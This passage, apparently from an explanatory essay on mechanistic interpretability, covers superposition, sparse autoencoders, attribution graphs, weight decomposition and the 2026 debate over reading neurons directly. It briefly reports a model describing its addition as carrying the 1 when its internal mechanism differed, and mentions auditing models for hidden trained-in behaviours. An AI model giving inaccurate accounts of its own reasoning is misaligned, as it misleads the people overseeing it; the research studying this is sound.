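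| Features present | Stored numbers | Arabic read back | DNA read back | Hebrew read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hebrew | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arabic and DNA | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it appears alone. If a text contains only Arabic, the reading for DNA is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. When two features appear together, the network recovers each at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Neither neuron has a clear meaning, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two.

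Overlapping the features gives a lower error than ignoring one only if the features are rare. If each is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of texts, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. A network that gave two features a neuron each and ignored the third would have an error of about 0.05. If each feature were present in half of all texts, the triangle's error would rise to 0.56, and ignoring a feature would be better.

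Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions, and how the networks stored them depended on how often the features were present. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

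Overlapping features interfere with each other much less in a large model. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, at most 10,000 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model could represent far more features than it has neurons.

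This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons on their own are not good evidence of superposition, because Bricken and colleagues still found them in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

They explain why with an imaginary model that has one neuron, either on or off, and reads four kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for one kind, the model has to guess among the other three whenever it is off, and the average loss is 0.82. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two, and the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of text. This gap in the evidence left open the possibility, claimed in 2026, that superposition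 was a misreading.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Given a list of activations *x*, it calculates a strength *f* for every feature and then rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*:

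*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)
*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training sets the encoder weights *W*ₑ, the two biases and the directions so as to minimise this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of strength. Without that penalty, many explanations could fit the same activations equally well. In the triangle, Arabic and DNA at strength 1 each produce the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87). But Arabic at 2, DNA at 2 and Hebrew at 1 produce them too, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the simpler explanation and 0.5 for the other.

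The penalty can also lead training to combine things that the network stored separately. Suppose the list has room for a fourth feature that points straight at (0.5, 0.87). This "Arabic with DNA" feature gives a perfect copy at strength 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.1, so training favours it. Researchers see a similar problem, called feature splitting, in real models. As the list gets longer, narrow features replace broad ones, and in the extreme an autoencoder could give every example in its training data its own feature.

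Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a language model with one block and 512 neurons, training autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations. The autoencoders produced lists of 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one list of 4,096 most closely. One feature in that list responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly.

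No single neuron in the model does what this feature does. The feature draws noticeably on 27 neurons, and the neuron most similar to it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A second model, trained from different random starting weights, had a closely matching feature.

The Arabic script feature is a convincing example, but Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically. In a random sample of text, the feature also missed the prefix "al-" five times, and another feature that responds to Arabic was active each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had independently reported success with the same kind of method a month earlier.

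Researchers then tried much larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and turning features up or down changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 the same year.

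These are real successes by the control test. But a list of features doesn't show how the features combine. It can show that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge without showing how the model uses that representation to reach an answer.

### Dallas, rabbits and 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a way to connect features into a sequence of steps. It uses a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for the MLP layers. These features are computed from the MLP layers' inputs and approximate their outputs, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives. For a single prompt, researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak connections, group similar features by hand and draw the result as an attribution graph.

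*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. In its simplest example, the model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote Austin. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then edited the original model, replacing its Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to Sacramento, as expected if the model uses the Texas step.

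The second example is a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to select a rhyme only at the last word, since models write one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

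They repeated the edit on a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. That could mean the model doesn't always plan, or that the replacement model lacks features for some words.

To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the sum as roughly 92 and another to look up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. This is a good reason to distrust Altman's suggestion that people can learn how a system thinks by asking it.

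One of the addition features was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This result would be very unlikely if the feature only recognised sums.

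These experiments did well on prediction and control, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

Some of their checks are also weaker than they look, because the editing procedure holds part of the model fixed, which guarantees that certain features will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

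The graphs are also incomplete. The replacement model differs from the original on every prompt, and "error nodes" make up the difference with numbers that nobody can interpret. The graphs also copy the original model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. When the model produced the opposite of "small", a crucial step worked by changing what the attention layers attended to, and the method could not detect it.

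### Evidence against the features

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's copy, then finding the point in the original model's training when its loss was equally high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites such a measurement for OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million features. Replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's copy made the model only as good as it had been after 10% of its pretraining computation.

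This is a poor score on an easy version of the replacement test. The test is easy because the autoencoder's copy uses the exact directions found in training, which no one has to understand. A layer rebuilt from researchers' written labels for the features would presumably do much worse.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. If autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should work well on messages unlike its training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, did better. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

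The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because they can reveal things nobody thought to label, while researchers can train a probe only for something they already know to look for and have labelled examples of. Still, the result counts against the idea that autoencoder features are the units the model computes with.

In early 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found a stranger problem when they trained autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing because their weights were still random. They scored the features automatically by having a language model describe each one and testing whether the description predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

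Even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can recover patterns that were already in the text. A long list of sensible-looking features is therefore no evidence that the network computes anything with them.

Bricken and colleagues had anticipated this objection, which is why they tested how removing the Arabic feature affected the model's predictions. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments on Dallas and *Polymer*, since edits to a random network would not turn Austin into Sacramento. Researchers have run such tests on only a tiny fraction of the millions of features they have listed.

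### Curves instead of directions

A single direction may also be the wrong shape for a feature. The networks that learned modular addition arranged numbers around circles, and a circle needs two dimensions. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions a finding that language models arrange numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them by rotation.

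This need not contradict the account of 36 + 59, with its features for numbers that end in 6 or 9. The two accounts come from different models, and both could describe the same kind of structure. If numbers go once round a circle for every ten, all the numbers that end in 6 are at the same point on it. A feature for "ends in 6" would be one short stretch of that circle.

Anthropic researchers described a case like this in October 2025. When text has lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the current line's length to predict where it will break. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line's current character count as a position along a curve. Each sparse feature is active over a certain range of lengths, so together the features cover the curve in pieces.

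In such cases the features are accurate but make a poor summary. A reader of the list would see a dozen separate detectors and could easily miss that they all measure one quantity. A better description would be shorter, but researchers would need to know the shape of the curve to find it, and standard autoencoders find only straight directions.

### Splitting the weights

A model's weights carry out its computations, and its activations are the results. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts and points out that reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Its researchers therefore try to split the weights into parts.

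A small example shows how this can help. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and these four weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every weight is in use whenever both inputs are on, so looking at the weights one at a time reveals no separate jobs. But the table is the sum of two simpler ones:

| Piece | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
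| P | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Q | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Piece P responds to the sum of the inputs and piece Q to the difference between them. If the inputs are (1, 1), Q contributes nothing, and P alone gives the correct output of (4, 4). If they are (1, −1), P contributes nothing, and Q gives (2, −2). The layer needs only one of its two pieces for each of these inputs.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out requirements for splitting a model's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each input should require as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. Braun and colleagues extended the method to a complete language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. They trained about 39,000 pieces, of which roughly 10,000 had any effect. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token.

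Deciding what "needed" means is the hard part. An easy test is to switch off all the supposedly unneeded pieces together and see whether the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues think this is too lenient, because two of those pieces might each matter a great deal but cancel each other out. If a piece is irrelevant to an input, switching it off should make no difference, whatever happens to the other irrelevant pieces. They therefore used a search procedure to look for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces that does the most damage when switched off.

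Given "The princess lost", the full model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Under the lenient test, six pieces of the model were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, so the explanation appears to perform better than the full model.

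But when the search partly switched the other pieces back on in the worst combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under the strict test, the explanation needed 150 pieces, which kept the probability at only 0.443. The six pieces can produce the right word, but other parts of the model make other words more likely, and many more pieces are needed to counteract them. Braun and colleagues traced the main routes and did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

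When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits. The warning seems justified, because many researchers have identified circuits by deleting everything else and checking that the model can still do the task, and the six-piece explanation passes that test easily. Some of those circuits may still be right. The worst case might never occur in normal use, and a strict enough search could break even a correct explanation by exploiting small accidental effects. Braun and colleagues don't know how strict the search should be.

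They do better on the replacement test than the GPT-4 autoencoder in one respect, because they replace nearly the whole model instead of one layer. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With only the pieces that the method rates as important for each token, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. At a loss of 3.02, the typical probability of the right token falls from 6.7% to 4.9%, and the model performs as well as it did after 8% of its training. The results are hard to compare with GPT-4's because the models differ so much in size. The pieces are also the model's own weights sorted into groups, so a good score would not show that anyone understood them.

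Braun and colleagues tested whether they could control the model by making it finish every emoticon as a surprised face, a task they picked because it looked easy. They edited one piece that was active at the start of emoticons. The edit worked, but ordinary retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

The method has two clearer advantages over autoencoders. It works on attention layers, where it found functions spread across several of the parallel units that make up each layer. It also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Braun and colleagues allowed it up to four times as many pieces, it left the extra ones unused. The team considers the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the model they tested, with 67 million parameters, is far smaller than the models people use.

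### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, so graphs can't explain the whole model unless researchers can combine them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, identify a central obstacle to combining them, which follows from superposition. In the triangle, Arabic lowers the reading for DNA by 0.5. This connection is a side effect of storing three features in two dimensions, but someone who mapped every connection might conclude that the network uses Arabic as evidence against DNA.

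In a model with millions of overlapping features, such accidental connections could vastly outnumber the useful ones. They cause less trouble on a single prompt, because most features are inactive and their connections can be ignored. Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem. Anyone who wants a general account of the model still has to deal with it.

Braun and colleagues designed their strict test with the same goal. If irrelevant pieces make no difference, researchers can combine the pieces that explain one prompt with those that explain another, and the combined set should still work for both. In principle, they could build up from single prompts to kinds of task and eventually to the whole model. But Braun and colleagues' pieces withstand only a weak search for damaging combinations. A longer search finds combinations that change the model's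 output completely.

Even a full set of graphs would not let anyone calculate the model's answer to a new question, because each graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt but not the rule that relates them. The description of neuron A in the exclusive-or network had the same problem when it left out how strongly the neuron responds.

Other researchers have stopped looking for parts and want answers in plain language. Several teams, including one at Anthropic, have trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These models can, for example, identify a persona that the other model was given in a hidden instruction. The method may prove useful, but the model that gives the answers is also unexplained. Its answers could also be plausible but misleading, which is the risk Lipton saw in post hoc explanations.

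Partial explanations are much more useful for showing that a mechanism exists, as with Texas and the planned rhymes, than for showing that one does not. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that their methods had missed a problem.

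## Can single neurons in large models be read directly?

Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and weight decomposition all start by replacing a model's neurons with units that researchers hope are easier to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that this step is mostly unnecessary because the neurons already make sense. He presents this as a working hypothesis and says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

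Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so it benefits if customers believe models can be read. But Cammarata also helped produce the best-known evidence against reading neurons, which he now says he misinterpreted.

### Cats, cars and dogs

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article "We were looking at it wrong".

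"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" only if it predicts something new. If the description is right, the neuron should respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car, and respond less to a car turned so that the V disappears. Checks like these are needed because an imaginative observer could find a common element in almost any two pictures.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says nothing in the network reads that combination. This is a serious problem for the old interpretation, because storing features on top of each other is useful only if something can separate them again, as the network with Arabic, DNA and Hebrew did. He also knows of no other published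 circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret. He thinks design problems had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made the result look even messier.

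He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks combined unrelated things when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures instead.

This counts against superposition in InceptionV1, but it is less informative about language models. In the toy networks described earlier, overlapping features helped only when the features were rare, and a language model must handle many rare things. Cammarata therefore needed evidence from language models too.

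### How one neuron gets several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

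The idea appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. As they developed, these neurons began responding to additional features that he considers reasonably related to their earlier ones.

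Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several things, so finding such a neuron does not show which explanation is right. Under superposition, a neuron can combine almost any two things that rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization each new response should begin close to an existing one. Researchers can check this in copies of a network saved at different stages of training.

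The weak point is the word "close", because a long enough chain of associations can connect any two things, and a person who already knows both ends can more easily fill in the steps between them. One control would be to ask the same judge to connect responses from two different neurons. If the judge succeeded nearly as often, the connections found among a single neuron's responses would mean little.

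A neuron can also respond to seemingly unrelated things because they call for the same output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

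Cammarata had the same problem with a neuron for the Titanic. The neuron's "unrelated" responses often came just before the word "boat", which his tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream, and found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so the evidence that neurons can be read directly does not come only from Goodfire. But their result concerns neurons' outputs, and predicting when the John neuron will be active still requires knowing about both the Gospel and the password cracker, and possibly about many other Johns.

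### Two poles per neuron

The neurons in the earlier examples used ReLU, so their activations were never negative. Many current language models, including the Qwen models that Goodfire studied, use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them after applying a function to the first:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

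SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The gate therefore decides whether the neuron is on, and the other sum can make its activation positive or negative:

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output direction, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction. One neuron can therefore have one effect when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and researchers call these the neuron's two poles. The John neuron acts through its negative pole.

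Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a model with about 33 billion parameters, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

In 2023 the results looked much worse. When Bricken and colleagues graded the neurons of their one-block model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

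Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models. But he also changed the standard by counting poles instead of whole neurons and allowing a main function to have offshoots. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

He is open about how much the 90% depends on such choices. The most important is the cut-off below which the audit ignores an activation. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A lower cut-off therefore makes each neuron appear to have more functions, although the extra ones tend to be related. An auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

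In the sets of neurons Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He warns that these samples were small, and says he would have left the figure out if early reviewers had not wanted at least a rough number.

### How many poles are left?

Small percentages of a large model are still large numbers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons. (This fits the model's size. Each neuron has three lists of 5,120 weights, which makes about 25 billion parameters, and most of the rest are in the attention layers.) With two poles per neuron, there are 3,276,800 poles to explain. If the percentages hold for the whole model, they divide up like this:

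| Cammarata's estimate | Share | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | 90% | 2,949,120 |
| Two related jobs | 7% | 229,376 |
| Not yet understood | 2% to 4% | 65,536 to 131,072 |

The last row comes to between 1,024 and 2,048 poles per layer. Whether that is a problem depends on how many poles a typical computation uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose a computation in Qwen3-32B uses 100 poles, and the unexplained ones are scattered at random. The chance that the computation uses no unexplained poles is 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) if 2% of poles are unexplained, and 1.7% if 4% are.

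Most explanations of that size would then have at least one gap. The gap might not matter much, and unexplained poles may cluster in certain layers rather than be scattered. But safety researchers have a particular reason to care about the unexplained poles, since a mechanism nobody expected would be hard to recognise.

### Testing the descriptions

An audit that sorts neurons into "understood" and "not understood" depends on someone's judgement. In November, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published more demanding tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is made up of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that is active for every token.

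They began by checking how many neurons the model needs at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2, the loss would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

Removing the weakest activations is the gentlest way to remove 92.2% of them. But the team did this in every layer at once, which made the test harder because many small errors could have built up, though they mostly did not. The remaining neurons kept their exact activations, so a good score shows which neurons matter on a given token but doesn't show that anyone understands them.

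The test also left the shared expert untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 18% once the shared expert is included. If the neurons to keep are selected from all of these on equal terms, 12% must be kept to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, which is still a small minority. The post covers 23 models, and in it inneratom-ai also announces a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

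Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the neuron's strong activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, possibly because both words end in "ado". The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

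AI research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this easy because few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, so a judge could do well by looking for the word. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder baseline, because the judge could get them right only if the description distinguished Colorado from western states in general.

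Overall accuracy can also hide many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is active in one passage in 10,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron is active and wrongly flag almost 50,000 others. The real false-alarm rate may be far lower than 5%, but an accuracy of 95% is compatible with both rates.

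The simulation test comes closer to the replacement standard. The judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. The team then removed the neuron, put the estimates in its place and measured how much of the damage to the model this repaired. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible estimates could undo, so the share of the total damage repaired can be smaller. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible estimates could undo 0.008 of this, repairing 73% of the 0.008 undoes about 0.0058. That leaves about 42% of the original damage.

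Still, simulation is a much harder test than detection, since the judge has to get the strength of the neuron's activation right. The substitute for neuron A in an earlier example failed because it got the strength wrong, although it was always right about whether A was on. The simulation test leaves the rest of the model working normally. It would be harder if researchers replaced every neuron with estimates at once, because errors in one layer would distort the inputs to the next.

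The descriptions also helped the team write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if a description only captured something that tends to accompany the real trigger. Success therefore shows that a description is accurate, but it may still be incomplete. For example, a record-breaking passage about Colorado would not reveal that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

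All of these results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range of values, and that these are also the activations the researchers can describe best. Reading neurons would be of little use if the influential activations were the hard ones to describe.

### Neurons or learned features?

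Before Goodfire, Arora and colleagues had also found that neurons work better than their reputation suggests. They reported in January 2026 that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. On the Dallas question, they found that small sets of neurons carried out steps such as going from the city to the state, and that steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

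*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) helps explain why both approaches can succeed. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer using sparse features, like the ones in attribution graphs. Many of these features are essentially single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions and correlated activations.

The other features are harder to judge. They change when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start, and they do not match how the real layer responds to small changes in its input. This suggests they are partly a product of the method. But they also include many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents, like the Arabic script feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model. A researcher who looked only at neurons might miss these concepts or have to piece them together from several neurons.

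### From labels to a computation

Correct labels for all 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B would describe when each pole is active and what it tends to promote, but a model's answer also depends on how strongly each neuron affects the others.

In the exclusive-or network, changing neuron C's weight on B from −2 to −1 would leave the labels for A and B correct, but the network would then compute whether at least one input is on, instead of exactly one. A new label for C could describe the changed behaviour, but explaining it requires the weight.

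Labelling neurons one at a time is a smaller job than checking their connections. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. The model's 64 layers form 2,016 pairs, each with about 655 million pairs of neurons, for a total of about 1.3 trillion neuron pairs. Attention layers add more routes by carrying information from one token to another.

Most of these connections probably do nothing useful, but researchers cannot recognise the useless ones by size alone. The 1.6 million neurons write to a residual stream with only 5,120 numbers per token, so their output directions overlap and create accidental connections like those in the triangle. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that such a connection can be strong even between two parts that are never active on the same text. Turner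 and colleagues found many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens, and have since studied the problem in a one-block model small enough that they could examine each connection's effect.

Neurons could therefore be easy to read even if the connections between them were hard to interpret. Linsefors (2026) takes a similar position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She thinks superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near their storage limit, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

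Her main reason is noise. In the triangle example, two features that appeared together each came back at half strength. A model that made such errors in its neurons as well as in the residual stream would accumulate too many, and she doubts that correcting them would be worth the capacity. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream, which is much narrower than all the MLP layers combined.

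Linsefors adds some evidence from Braun and colleagues' weight decomposition, which found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLP layers. If each layer contained more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on one 67-million-parameter model and assumes the method found all the pieces.

Even when researchers know what two contributions to the residual stream do separately, they may not know what the two do together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each worked well for one task. Adding them together steered the model towards an unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that a model's own neurons often do, but it does show that researchers can't always infer the effect of a combination from the labels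 of its parts.

Models also seem to store facts in combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines groups of neurons and cites Cammarata's essay as a motivation for studying neurons and their circuits directly.

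### How other researchers responded

According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Three well-known researchers were much less enthusiastic.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fair in October, when the language-model figures came from preliminary audits and the companion paper had not appeared. It is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published tests that their descriptions could have failed. The second criticism is still reasonable, because those tests examine neurons individually and leave open how to combine the results.

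Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand only a tiny share of the ways they interact. In Qwen3-32B, 0.01% of the pairs of neurons would be about 130 million, surely more than anyone has checked, so by that count Hilton's estimate might even be generous.

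Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. On this point, he and his critics are closer than the percentages suggest, although the title of his essay does not indicate this.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. His view has some support, because Arora and colleagues had already made a case for neurons nine months earlier. The practical gains have also been modest so far. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders had similarly done worse than linear probes at Google DeepMind. Neurons steered models about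 as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. None of these uses required training a second network or labelling examples.

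## Does sheer size put a network beyond human understanding?

If someone wrote a correct label for each of the 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B, a person who spent ten seconds on each label would need about four and a half working years to read them. The biggest models have more than 30 times as many parameters. Numbers like these tempt people to conclude that nobody could ever understand such a model. Written out in steps, the argument is:

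1. No person can survey a trillion parameters.
2. If no person can survey something, nobody can understand it.
3. So nobody can understand a network with a trillion parameters.

No person could survey every parameter in a network with a trillion of them. At one parameter per second, it would take nearly 32,000 years. *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) makes a milder argument from size, that language models are hard to interpret more because of their "sheer size" than because their individual parts are complex. But concluding that such a network is beyond human understanding also requires assuming that understanding it takes a full survey, which is much easier to doubt.

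### Chips and worms

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, has 80 billion transistors. Nobody has looked at them one by one, yet engineers understand such chips well enough to find faults in them and design better ones.

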